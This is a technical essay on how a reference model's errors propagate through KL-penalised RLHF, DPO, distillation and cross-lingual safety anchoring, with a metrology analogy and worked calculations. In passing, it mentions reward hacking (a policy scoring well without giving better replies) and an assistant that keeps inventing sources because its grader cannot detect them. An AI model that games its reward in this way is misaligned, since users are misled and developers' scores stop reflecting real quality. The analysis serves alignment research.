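# How errors in a reference model propagate when alignment is anchored to it

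## Anchors in alignment training and the basic ideas of measurement

Alignment training adjusts a language model, after it has learned to predict text, so that it behaves as its developers intend. Many methods keep the model close to an anchor, which is either another model or the model's own behaviour in one language. An anchor makes training steadier and often cheaper. But it also has faults, and a method that keeps a model close to the anchor's good behaviour can keep it close to the bad behaviour too.

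Suppose an assistant sometimes invents a source when a user asks for one, and its developers are willing to accept this in one reply in a thousand. They train it to score well with an automatic grader while staying near an earlier model, which invents sources in one reply in a hundred, ten times too often. The grader cannot distinguish invented sources from real ones, so nothing in the training pushes the rate down, and the training penalizes moving away from the earlier model. The finished assistant will therefore still invent a source in about one reply in a hundred, even though its scores from the grader may have risen.

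The target behaviour is the behaviour the developers want, and error is any departure from it. Imported error is the part of a trained model's error that comes from its anchor. Transfer error is the part that training adds and the anchor never had. It can arise, for instance, when the model learns to give replies that score well but that no user would want.

Metrology, the science of measurement, has long dealt with a similar problem, because laboratories calibrate their instruments against standards that are slightly wrong. Metrologists account for the resulting errors with traceability and uncertainty budgets, which are routine for measurements of mass and voltage. Applying these methods to the anchors of language models is a proposal, not an established practice.

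### Policy, reward and KL divergence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So for any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over replies. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this distribution a policy and write π(y|x) for the probability of reply y to prompt x.

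The reward is a number that scores a reply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) it comes from a reward model, a second network that has learned from people's choices between pairs of replies. For mathematics and code it often comes from a program that checks the answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, gives the usual training goal, which in simplified notation is:

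maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy in training, π_ref is the fixed reference model, and the second term measures how far the policy departs from the reference. E is the average over prompts and over replies drawn from the policy. The constant β (beta) sets how heavily the objective penalizes departure, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The best policy under this objective is the reference with each reply's probability scaled up or down according to its reward, so two replies with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference.

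The KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) of a distribution P from a distribution Q is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y))

where the sum runs over all replies. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Nobody can sum over every possible reply, so in practice the training code draws replies from the policy, computes the log-probability of each under both models, and averages the difference.

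Swapping P and Q changes the KL divergence, so "KL distance" is a loose term. In the example of invented sources, suppose all replies are sorted into those with an invented source and those without. If the policy had reached the acceptable rate of 0.001 while the reference stood at 0.01, KL(π ‖ π_ref) would be 0.0067 nats and KL(π_ref ‖ π) would be 0.0141. If the policy then stopped inventing sources altogether, KL(π ‖ π_ref) would rise only to 0.010 nats, but KL(π_ref ‖ π) would become infinite because the sum would divide by zero.

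The standard penalty puts the policy first in the KL divergence, a form called reverse KL. The penalty is large when the policy adopts behaviors that the reference model rarely shows, but very small when it drops one of the reference's rare behaviors. The assistant could therefore have reached the right rate with a divergence of less than a hundredth of a nat, but it stays at the wrong rate because the change earns no extra reward from the grader. Forward KL puts the reference first and penalizes the policy for leaving out what the reference does, which Lambert notes is closer to the goal of imitation.

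### Three kinds of anchoring

A KL penalty penalizes the policy for diverging from a frozen copy of an earlier model. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), this reference is typically a snapshot from after supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies) and before any reinforcement learning. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) says the penalty is meant to preserve the reference's existing knowledge and to limit reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score without giving better replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of reference but trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, with no separate reward model. Lambert lists several reasoning models, including Magistral and Skywork OR-1, whose developers removed the penalty because their training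 runs had grown longer and their rewards had become harder to game. Even without the penalty, a policy may stay close to the model it started from. Lambert also reports experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which many policies could solve a new task, and reinforcement learning tended to arrive at one close to the starting model in KL divergence.

In distillation, a student model learns to copy a teacher. The simplest method is to train the student on replies the teacher has written. The student can also learn to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which gives a richer signal. Both methods amount to minimising the KL divergence KL(teacher ‖ student). In on-policy distillation, the student writes the replies and the teacher's probabilities score each token, which reverses the divergence to KL(student ‖ teacher). The student thus practises recovering from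 its own mistakes, which it would never encounter in the teacher's text. Lambert describes recent recipes that merge several specialist teachers into one student, with nine teachers for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. When developers use distillation alone, the only training goal is to match the teacher's behaviour, with no separate reward to counteract the anchor.

Cross-lingual anchoring uses the model's behaviour in one language as the pattern for the others. The anchor is usually English, because safety training tends to work better there. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared aligned and unaligned models in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. It found that safety training reduced usefulness more in most of the other languages than in English, and that many of those languages also gained less protection. *MPO* (2025) measures the reward gap in the dominant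 language, which is the margin by which the model favours a safe reply over an unsafe one, and trains the other languages towards the same gap. Other methods align the model's internal representations across languages or distil from the dominant one. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) strengthens network pathways shared by several languages, which reduced the success rates of one set of multilingual attacks in less-resourced languages from above 37% to below 11%. Results also depend on the choice of anchor language. In the *MPO* experiments, using the gap from Arabic, the second-safest language, brought no effective improvement, and Chinese was a better anchor than English for the model Qwen2.5.

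### Error, uncertainty and traceability

Metrologists distinguish error from uncertainty. The error of a result is its difference from the true value, and nobody knows it exactly because the true value is unknown. The *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), describes uncertainty as "the doubt about the true value" that remains after measuring. A standard uncertainty quantifies this doubt as a standard deviation. A result can be very close to the true value and still have a large uncertainty.

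Averaging repeated measurements reduces errors that vary between them. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the basic handbook on measurement uncertainty, gives an example of twenty temperature readings with a mean of 100.14 °C and a standard deviation of 1.49 °C. The standard uncertainty of the mean is 1.49 divided by the square root of twenty, or 0.33 °C. Bias is error that stays the same on every repetition, so averaging doesn't reduce it. If the thermometer reads one degree high, all twenty readings and their mean are one degree too high, but the scatter is unchanged. Information about the bias has to come from another source, such as the thermometer's calibration certificate.

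Whether an error is random or systematic depends on which stage of a process is being considered. JCGM observes that a random component in one measurement can become systematic in the next if the next takes the first result as an input. The same holds for models. The data order and random seed used to train the reference model are matters of chance, and another run might have produced a model that invented one source in three hundred replies. Once developers have frozen the reference model and trained ten others against it, all ten share the error that chance introduced, and training an eleventh will not average it out.

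Lambert's rule of thumb for preference data fits the same pattern: data from people is high in noise and low in bias, and the reverse is true of data from AI models. Collecting more data reduces noise but not bias. An unrecognised bias is worse still, because it adds to the error without appearing in the uncertainty estimate.

Most results depend on several inputs, each with its own uncertainty. When the inputs are independent, the law of propagation of uncertainty combines them:

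u²(y) = c₁² u²(x₁) + c₂² u²(x₂) + … + c_N² u²(x_N)

Each u is a standard uncertainty. Each c is a sensitivity coefficient, the amount by which the result y changes per unit change in that input. One can find it by differentiating the formula for y, or experimentally by changing one input while holding the others fixed. In an example from JCGM, a voltage is the sum of an average reading, with an uncertainty of 12 microvolts, and a correction, with an uncertainty of 8.7 microvolts. Both coefficients are 1, so the combined uncertainty is the square root of 12² + 8.7², or about 15 microvolts. Plain addition would give nearly 21. Because the terms are squared before they are added, the largest dominates, and reducing a small one has little effect on the total. An uncertainty budget is a table of these terms. The formula treats the result as a linear function of its inputs, which is usually accurate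 enough when the uncertainties are small. It needs extra terms when inputs share an error.

*Modelling Metrological Traceability* (Hall, 2025) explains that calibration has two phases. A laboratory first records how an instrument responds to standards whose values were established elsewhere, then uses that record to turn later readings into values. Those standards were themselves calibrated against better ones, and so on up to a primary standard. The field's official vocabulary defines metrological traceability as a property of a measurement result that is tied to a stated reference by a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations", each of which adds uncertainty. Hall notes that requiring documentation is unusual in a scientific definition, and explains it by the need to audit the chain. Traceability lets a reader find out how inaccurate a result may be, but doesn't make the result accurate,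 and it depends on including every significant source of uncertainty. JCGM warns that omitting one can break the chain.

### One standard and two weighings

Hall illustrates all this with a balance that has a fixed offset O, so that it reads too high or too low by the same amount for every load. When a mass M is on the pan, the reading is

x = M + O + E

where E is the random error of that one reading. To find the offset, the laboratory puts a mass standard on the pan. The value on the standard's certificate is m_std, but its actual mass is m_std − E_std, and nobody knows E_std. The balance reads x_cal, and the laboratory takes x_cal − m_std as its estimate of the offset. It subtracts this estimate from every later reading. Working through the algebra gives, for a later load,

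M = x − (x_cal − m_std) − E_std + (E_cal − E)

The laboratory reports the first two terms on the right, and the rest are unknown. The random errors E_cal and E differ from one reading to the next. E_std, the error of the standard, enters every weighing that uses this calibration with the same size and sign.

Suppose a standard is certified at 100.000 g but has an actual mass of 99.990 g. The balance reads 0.200 g too high, and random errors are negligible. The balance shows 100.190 g for the standard, so the laboratory calculates an offset of 0.190 g. An object of exactly 50 g then reads 50.200 g, which the laboratory corrects to 50.010 g. An object of exactly 30 g comes out as 30.010 g. Both results are 10 mg too high, and repeating the measurements will not reveal the error.

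Subtract one result from the other, though, and the answer is 20.000 g, which is exactly right. In symbols, for loads a and b,

M_a − M_b = x_a − x_b − (E_a − E_b)

E_std cancels, along with the offset and everything else that came from the calibration. The law of propagation gives the corresponding result for uncertainties. If the standard uncertainty is 6 mg for the standard and 3 mg for each reading, a single weighing has a standard uncertainty of √(36 + 9 + 9), about 7.3 mg. Averaging a hundred readings at each step reduces this to 6.0 mg, and more readings cannot bring it below the standard's own 6 mg. The difference between two single readings has an uncertainty of only 4.2 mg. Recalibrating before each weighing does not help if the laboratory uses the same standard. Hall shows that the random errors of the two calibrations then remain in the difference, while the standard's error still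 cancels.

The cancellation helps when one only wants the difference between two masses, but it also means that comparing things calibrated to the same standard cannot reveal the standard's error, however many comparisons one makes and however precise they are. Similarly, if a model invents a source once in a hundred replies, two assistants trained against it may do the same. Comparing the assistants with each other or with the earlier model will then show no difference, but somebody can detect the fault by looking up the sources.

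Agreement with a reference can also be much closer than agreement with what the reference stands for. JCGM gives the example of a voltage standard calibrated against an agreed value for a physical constant. Its uncertainty was 2 parts in 100 million relative to the agreed value, but 40 parts in 100 million relative to the volt, because the agreed value was itself uncertain. Similarly, a small KL divergence from a reference model indicates closeness to that model, not to what the model stands for.

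The cancellation is exact only for a balance whose only fault is a fixed offset. Hall then considers a balance that also stretches or shrinks differences, with a reading of G·M + O + E, where G is the gain. Finding G requires two standards, and an error in G carries over into every difference between two loads. A gain wrong by one part in ten thousand would shift the 20 g difference by 2 mg. Similarly, if one of the two assistants had a grader that caught some of the invented sources, a comparison would show a difference between the assistants, but not how far either was from one in a thousand.

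### How far the likeness goes

The correspondence, in outline, runs as follows.

| Weighing | Alignment training |
|---|---|
| Mass standard | Anchor |
| Value on the certificate | The behaviour developers take the anchor to have |
| Unknown error of the standard | The anchor's departure from the target behaviour |
| Calibration | Training against the anchor |
| Later weighings | The trained model's replies |
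| Chain back to a primary standard | The models and data from which the anchor came |

The row for calibration is the weakest. A laboratory that calibrates a balance learns its offset, with an uncertainty, and corrects later readings for it. Training changes the model itself and does not normally produce the statement of uncertainty that traceability requires at every link. It is closer to adjustment, where a technician turns a screw until the balance reads correctly with the standard on the pan. JCGM notes that the standard's uncertainty still counts after an adjustment, so that part of the reasoning still applies. But a balance has nothing like a reward, which can counteract the anchor's error or add to it. The standard's error passes into a weighing in full, with a coefficient of magnitude exactly one, whereas how much of the anchor's error reaches a model has to be worked out separately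 for each training method.

JCGM wrote its rules mainly for a measurand (the quantity one intends to measure) with an essentially unique value, such as a mass. A model is not a single quantity of this kind. When something can only be described by a distribution, the measurands are the set of quantities that describe the distribution, and a policy would need an enormous number of them. In practice, one has to be chosen. The 2023 guide allows this, since the property measured may belong to a "virtual object", but the choice must be exact. Giving the length of a steel bar to the nearest micrometre, for example, requires stating the temperature and pressure. For a language model, the equivalent conditions are the prompts, their format, the language and the sampling settings, and they can matter enormously. Lambert mentions changes of prompt format that took a model's score from 60% to nearly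 zero. Even under fixed conditions, repeated runs of GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions, had a standard deviation of 1.48 points, compared with 0.22 for the broader test MMLU.

A metrologist would recognise the share of replies that contain an invented source as a quantity, once its conditions are fixed. On one list of English prompts, the earlier model's share is 0.01 and the target is 0.001. On the same prompts in Thai, the earlier model's share could be quite different, and someone would have to measure it separately.

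## How a KL penalty carries the reference model's errors

A KL penalty passes the reference model's errors to the trained policy in full, whatever the value of β. A reward that scores the faulty outputs lower can offset these errors, but the size of the reward difference needed depends on β. Both results follow from the formula for the policy that maximises the penalised objective.

### The best policy under the penalty

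Written out for a single prompt, with r(y) short for r(x, y), the training goal is to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

over every distribution π whose probabilities add up to one. The usual derivation, set out in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), adds a multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

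r(y) − β · [log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives the optimum

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Only one policy achieves the best score. According to *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), any other policy falls short of it by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*), so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the divergence from π*.

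Now compare a bad reply b with a good reply g. Dividing one formula by the other removes Z, and taking logarithms leaves a sum:

log[π*(b)/π*(g)] = log[π_ref(b)/π_ref(g)] − Δ/β

Here Δ = r(g) − r(b) is the reward gap against the bad reply. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this identity to examine DPO in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. It also gives what metrologists call sensitivity coefficients, the factors that multiply each input's error in the result. If the reference's log-odds are too high by 0.1, the policy's are too high by 0.1 whatever β is, while an error of 0.1 in the reward gap makes the policy's log-odds wrong by 0.1/β. Ignoring the sign, the coefficients are therefore 1 for the reference, as for the mass standard in a weighing, and 1/β for the reward gap.

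A behaviour such as inventing a source covers many replies, and the same algebra works for the whole group. The optimal policy's odds of inventing a source are the reference's odds, multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's replies that invent one and divided by the same average over its replies that don't. The coefficient on the reference's log-odds is still 1. When β is small, though, the highest-scoring replies dominate these averages, so a few replies with invented sources that the grader fails to detect can keep the odds of the whole group high.

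### A fault that is ten times too common

In the example of invented sources, the target rate is 0.1% and the reference model's rate is 1%. The odds are 1 to 999 and 1 to 99, and their natural logarithms differ by about 2.31.

Suppose developers replace the grader, which could not recognise invented sources, with one that gives a gap of 1 against the bad reply, and β is 0.5. The log-odds fall by 2, which takes the rate from 1% to 0.137%. With the same grader and a reference that was already right, at 0.1%, training would have reached 0.0135%. Both rates fall, but the wrong reference still leaves the odds ten times higher than the right one would. Other values of β give the same ratio:

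| β, with a reward gap of 1 | Final rate if the reference gives 1% | Final rate if the reference gives 0.1% | Ratio of the odds | Extra gap needed to cancel the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37% | 0.037% | 10.1 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.137% | 0.0135% | 10.1 | 1.16 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 22 million | 10.1 | 0.23 |

The rate of 0.137% looks close to the target only because two opposing shifts in the log-odds nearly cancel. The reference adds 2.31 and the reward subtracts 2, leaving the log-odds 0.31 above the target. If the reward pushed the rate well below the target, nobody would mind for invented sources, but they would for refusals, because an assistant can also refuse too rarely.

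To cancel the imported error, the reward gap must be 2.31β larger than it would need to be with a correct reference. Some published methods build this compensation into the reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, studied settings in which several good replies earn the same reward, which is common when a program checks the answers. Lowering β does not change the ratio between the probabilities of such replies. Their method, MARA, raises the reward of good replies that the reference rarely gives until they are as probable as the common ones. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* goes further in a small mathematical model, using a reward that measures how far the reference under- or over-weights each output, which makes the optimum exactly the target distribution. But MARA needs a way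 to recognise good replies and the second method needs the target distribution, and a grader that cannot tell real sources from invented ones provides neither.

The optimum favours the bad reply, even though the reward correctly prefers the good one, when the reference's log-odds for the bad reply exceed Δ/β. With a reward gap Δ of 1 and β at 0.5, the threshold is 2, which the reference exceeds if it gives the bad reply more than about 7.4 times the probability of the good one. Yang and colleagues point out that this is the correct trade-off under the penalised objective, not a failure of optimisation. However, it breaks an assumption in the derivation of DPO.

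### Replies the reference never gives

If the reference model π_ref gives a reply y zero probability, the optimal policy π* does too, however high the reward, because the KL penalty would be infinite for any policy that could produce y. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) cites this as the reason some training runs fail to find new solutions that would have earned high rewards.

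Language models normally give every token some probability, so exact zeros are rare, but very small probabilities have much the same effect. Suppose the reference gives the right reply to a question once in a billion attempts. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of about 2.1 would be enough to raise that reply's probability to one half. But training can only reward replies it samples, and a run that draws a million replies to that question will almost certainly never sample the right one. The same limit protects against bad replies that the reference never gives. Someone who checks only the replies the reference gives will therefore not notice the good replies it is missing.

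### Why a perfect reward is not enough

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the penalty itself biases the result. On questions of taste or opinion, they want a model's replies to divide in the same proportions as people's preferences, which is a different target from a fixed rate of bad replies. If 70% of people prefer one of two replies, the model should give that reply 70% of the time.

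People usually train reward models on the assumption that the reward gap between two replies equals the log-odds that a person prefers one to the other (the Bradley-Terry model). If 70% of people prefer one reply, a perfect reward model would therefore score it 0.85 higher. With β at 1, the policy reproduces the 70–30 split only if the reference is evenly divided between the two replies. If the reference favours the majority's choice 80–20, the policy gives that reply 90% of the time, because the reference's lean is added to a reward that already fully reflects people's preferences. If the reference instead gives the majority's choice only 1% of the time, the policy gives it about 2.3% of the time. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the policy almost entirely leaves out one of the two views.

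They also show that the bias remains if training replaces the KL divergence with any other f-divergence (a broad family that includes both directions of KL). *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum for forward KL, which is

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

with λ a constant larger than any reward. Each probability is still the reference's probability times a factor that depends on the reward. In the example with β at 0.5 and a gap of 1, a reference rate of 1% leads to 0.33% and a reference rate of 0.1% to 0.033%, so the odds are again about ten times too high. Cancelling the error would take a reward gap of about 4.5, compared with 1.16 under the standard penalty.

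The choice of divergence may matter more for the variety of replies. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have neglected other f-divergences as a way to stop reinforcement learning from narrowing a model's range of solutions. But GX-Chen and colleagues found that variety depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and how large the rewards are relative to the reference's probabilities.

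### Matching preferences without the reference

As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching, which replaces the KL penalty with the term −log π(y). The average of this term is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its replies are. The reference no longer appears in the objective, so the coefficient on its error falls from 1 to 0. The optimum is then proportional to exp(r(y)), which reproduces the reward model's preferences exactly. They prove that no other regulariser that depends only on the prompt and the policy's probability does this, apart from variants with added terms that don't change the optimum.

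The first version failed in practice. With the small model OPT-1.3B, its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is per token, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. In one example, the larger Llama-2-7B repeated the word "thank" over and over. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless. The reference had kept these strings improbable, and the reward model had not learned to score them.

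The KL penalty is the sum of an entropy term and a cross-entropy term, and only the cross-entropy term involves the reference. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the two terms separate weights, a for entropy and c for cross-entropy. The optimum is then proportional to π_ref(y)^(c/a) · exp(r(y)/a), so the coefficient on the reference's error becomes c/a. Setting c/a to one half would halve the imported error in the example, leaving the odds about three times too high instead of ten. But it would also weaken all of the reference's correct preferences. With no reward gap, a bad reply that the reference gives 1% of the time would rise to 9%, and one that it gives 0.1% of the time would rise to 3%.

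Xiao and colleagues reintroduced the reference model as a filter. Their conditional version drops the KL penalty for replies to which the reference gives a probability of at least α, and keeps it for the rest. They tested it on a public dataset of human preferences. For each test prompt, they generated two replies and measured the KL divergence between the policy's split across the two and the reward model's. The average divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B, where zero would be a perfect match.

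The Llama gain was measured at β = 1 and the OPT gain at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, ordinary KL training already brought Llama to 1.53, and the conditional method improved this only to 1.33. Comparisons across values of β are rough because β also rescales the rewards in these experiments. The method also had drawbacks. In the run that scored 1.57, the average reply grew from 108 to 254 tokens, perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and entropy fell, although the method is meant to encourage it.

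The filter also limits how well the remedy corrects rare faults. Xiao and colleagues used thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5. In the two-reply example, a bad reply with a reference probability of 1% falls below all of these, so the penalty still applies to it and its odds stay ten times too high. Conditional preference matching corrects the reference's preferences among its common replies, but it would not remove an invented source that appears in one reply out of a hundred.

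### What lowering β costs

The KL penalty exists partly to contain errors in the reward, as *Advantage Matching* (2026) notes. This is the main objection to lowering β so that the reward can overcome the reference more easily. *SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) found that an anchor can concentrate training on a model's habitual ways of reasoning, but warns that removing it can let the model exploit flaws in the reward. It therefore keeps the anchor and reshapes the reference during training, using signals such as the model's uncertainty.

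Suppose the grader scores replies with invented sources 0.2 higher than honest replies because the sources look scholarly. If the reference model invents sources in 1% of its replies, a β of 0.5 gives a final rate of 1.5%, and a β of 0.1 gives 7%. At 0.01, practically every reply contains an invented source. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* mentions a β of 0.001 as an example of weak regularisation. At that setting, an error of 0.01 in the reward gap multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

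Lowering β makes the policy depend more on the reward and less on the reference, which helps only if the reward is right about the behaviour in question. Even a perfect reward can then do harm when the policy should give a mix of answers. If the reference gives two answers equally often and β is 0.1, a 70–30 preference between them produces a policy that gives the majority's choice 99.98% of the time.

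The two errors may also be linked. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people who rate replies prefer familiar text, which adds a term α · log π_ref(y) to the reward. (This α is unrelated to the threshold above.) The coefficient on the reference's log-odds then becomes 1 + α/β, which is greater than 1 and grows as β falls. Their evidence comes from 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct. The raters still found the more typical reply more helpful, and the paper estimates α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model is used to measure typicality. Those estimates use the average log-probability per token, so they can't be plugged into a formula for whole replies. If α and β were both 0.1, for example, the coefficient would be 2. If the reference gave a familiar misconception three times the probability of the correct answer, and the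 two were otherwise equally rewarded, the policy would then give it nine times the probability. The same rule would make a rare fault rarer, so the danger is greatest for mistakes that are common in the reference and also look familiar to the raters.

### How real training departs from the formula

The formula assumes that the policy can take any form and that the optimiser finds the best one. Real training usually starts from the reference and stops before it reaches the optimum. In an idealised version, each reply's log-probability moves at a rate set by its reward minus its penalty. The policy's log-odds are then always the reference's log-odds minus some fraction of Δ/β, and the fraction grows from zero towards one. In the example, stopping when the fraction is one half would give a shift of 1 instead of 2, and a rate of 0.37% instead of 0.137%. Stopping early therefore has the same effect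 as a larger β: it reduces the reward's contribution but leaves the coefficient on the reference's error at 1. Xiao and colleagues say early stopping can reduce the bias they describe but cannot eliminate it, because the optimum is itself biased.

Even without a KL penalty, the reference model still influences the result if training starts from it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as only counteracting the tendency of reward maximisation to favour a few outcomes. It also shows that, under idealised dynamics, the log-ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly during training, beginning at its value in the starting model. If the two outcomes have equal rewards, the log-ratio stays at that initial value.

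Real networks also add transfer error, because they cannot adjust each reply separately. As a result, a network's score can rise while it moves further from the ideal policy that the formula describes. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with small models in which each token depends only on the one before, so they could not represent the ideal policy exactly. Across eight random starting models, training with a KL penalty drove the share of valid outputs towards 100% while their variety collapsed. When the reward had a large weight, the trained models ended up further from the ideal policy than other models of the same simple type. The closest model of this type, measured by forward KL, produced valid outputs only 43% of the time.

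Training can go wrong even without that limitation. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, with exact gradients and a separate parameter for every reply. The policy can come close to the best possible reward only if the penalty is weak. But a weak penalty lets the policy lose probability on the best replies early in training, and pulls it back strongly only after that probability has become exponentially small. Until then, the policy can be less likely than the reference to give the best replies, which is an error the reference did not have.

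The penalty in the code may also differ from the one in the formula. Much training is off-policy, meaning the replies come from an earlier version of the model. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to weight each common version of the penalty so that its gradient matches the intended objective. With the wrong weighting, the effective β differs from the one developers set, so calculating 1/β from their setting will misstate how strongly reward errors affect the policy.

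## How direct preference optimization uses a wrong reference

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims for the same optimum as training with a KL penalty, but learns from a fixed set of reply pairs, each with one preferred and one rejected reply. The loss includes the reference model's probabilities for both replies, so when the reference ranks a pair wrongly, the error directly affects training.

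### The loss for one pair

Let m be the policy's margin on a pair, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of the preferred reply's probability to the rejected reply's. Let m_ref be the reference's margin. A negative margin means that the model gives the rejected reply the higher probability.

Rearranging the formula for the KL-penalised optimum gives the reward gap between the two replies as β(m − m_ref). The Bradley-Terry model converts a reward gap into the probability that a person prefers the first reply. DPO adjusts the policy to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, which gives the loss

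loss = −log σ(β(m − m_ref)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Only the difference between the margins matters, so lowering the reference's margin by 3 lets the policy reach the same loss with a margin 3 lower. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, give the optimum when the data contain the true share α of people who prefer the first reply. In terms of margins it is

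m* = m_ref + (1/β) · log(α/(1 − α))

The coefficient on the reference's log-odds is again 1. If the reference's log-odds for the first of two replies are −3, 70% of people prefer that reply, and β is 1, then the optimal log-odds are −2.15. Even a perfectly trained policy would therefore assign a higher probability to the reply that most people rejected. With β at 0.1, the optimal log-odds are about 5.5.

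### Why training slows too early

The slope of the loss with respect to m is −β · σ(−β(m − m_ref)). The σ factor weights each pair's effect on the policy. Training normally starts from the reference, where m equals m_ref, so every pair begins with a weight of 1/2 (*Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, 2026). The weight then falls as m rises above m_ref, whether or not the policy ranks the pair correctly.

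Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*. In their example, β is 1, the reference margin is −3 and the policy has reached −1. The policy still gives the rejected reply 2.7 times the probability of the preferred one, but the weight has already fallen to 0.119. The last column below shows the weight with a neutral reference.

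| Policy margin | Probability of rejected reply relative to preferred | Weight, reference margin −3 | Weight, reference margin 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 20 times | 0.500 | 0.953 |
| −2 | 7.4 times | 0.269 | 0.881 |
| −1 | 2.7 times | 0.119 | 0.731 |
| 0 | equal | 0.047 | 0.500 |

Meanwhile the loss on this pair has dropped from 0.69 to 0.13, so a developer watching it would think the pair was nearly learned. The policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss falls below log(1 + e^(β·m_ref)), which is 0.049 here. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes a misranked pair as pushing the sigmoid σ towards saturation, where the curve is nearly flat. That is true at any given policy margin, but not at the start of training, when all pairs have equal weight in the gradient.

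The weight never reaches zero, so with a fixed label and enough training the policy would learn the right order. But real runs are short, and Yuan and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data. Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely corrected the order when the reference had it wrong.

How much this matters depends on β. Margins for whole replies are often far larger than 3 because they sum over many tokens. Yang and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 46.69 for the reference margins of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For a pair with a reference margin of −47, the weight when the policy becomes neutral is 0.009 if β is 0.1, but 0.38 if β is 0.01. Premature satisfaction is therefore severe when β is 0.1 and fairly mild when it is 0.01.

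### How often the reference has the order wrong

Yuan and colleagues calculated the reference margin for every training pair in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with about 61,000 pairs. They used three references built on Llama-3-8B: the pretrained model, a version fine-tuned on example conversations, and a version further aligned with SimPO, a method that uses no reference. The stronger references gave the rejected reply the higher probability less often, but even the best did so in about 45% of pairs.

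Random guessing would rank 50% of pairs wrongly, so with a 45% error rate, the reference margin holds very little information about which reply people prefer. But the error rate doesn't measure how often the reference behaves badly. Yuan and colleagues did not adjust for length, and every extra token lowers a reply's probability. Chen and colleagues note that preferred replies are usually longer, which makes models look worse at ranking. For example, Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42% of pairs correctly on one dataset by total probability, and 54% by average probability per token. The per-token average isn't simply a better measure, because models don't sample from length-averaged probabilities.

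A reference can also rank replies correctly and still be wrong. In the example of invented sources, simplified to one honest reply and one with an invented source, the earlier model gives the honest reply 99% of the time. Its margin is +4.6, but the target is +6.9. This reference would pass a test that checks only the sign of the margin, even though its error rate is ten times the target rate.

### Clipping the reference margin

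Yuan and colleagues propose a remedy, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), which changes one line of code to replace m_ref in the loss with max(0, m_ref). The loss then treats the reference as neutral whenever it prefers the rejected reply. In their example, this raises the weight from 0.119 to 0.731. When the reference prefers the chosen reply, HyPO is identical to DPO, so it would not help with the invented sources.

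To isolate the effect, one experiment compared DPO with HyPO by training Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, with the same starting model, reference and β of 0.01 for both. The policy ordered 55.9% of held-out pairs correctly after DPO and 60.4% after HyPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's replies with those of a GPT-4 baseline, the length-adjusted win rate was 24.3% after DPO and 28.8% after HyPO. Adding a term to DPO that rewards the preferred reply raised the win rate only to 26.1%.

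The paper's headline result is larger, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO across four starting models, but that version of HyPO also uses a better reference and requires an extra margin on every pair. For the Llama-3-8B base model, the full method reached 34.7%, a gain of 10.4 points over DPO. Clipping alone accounts for 4.5 of those points, and most of the rest came from the better reference, a model aligned with SimPO.

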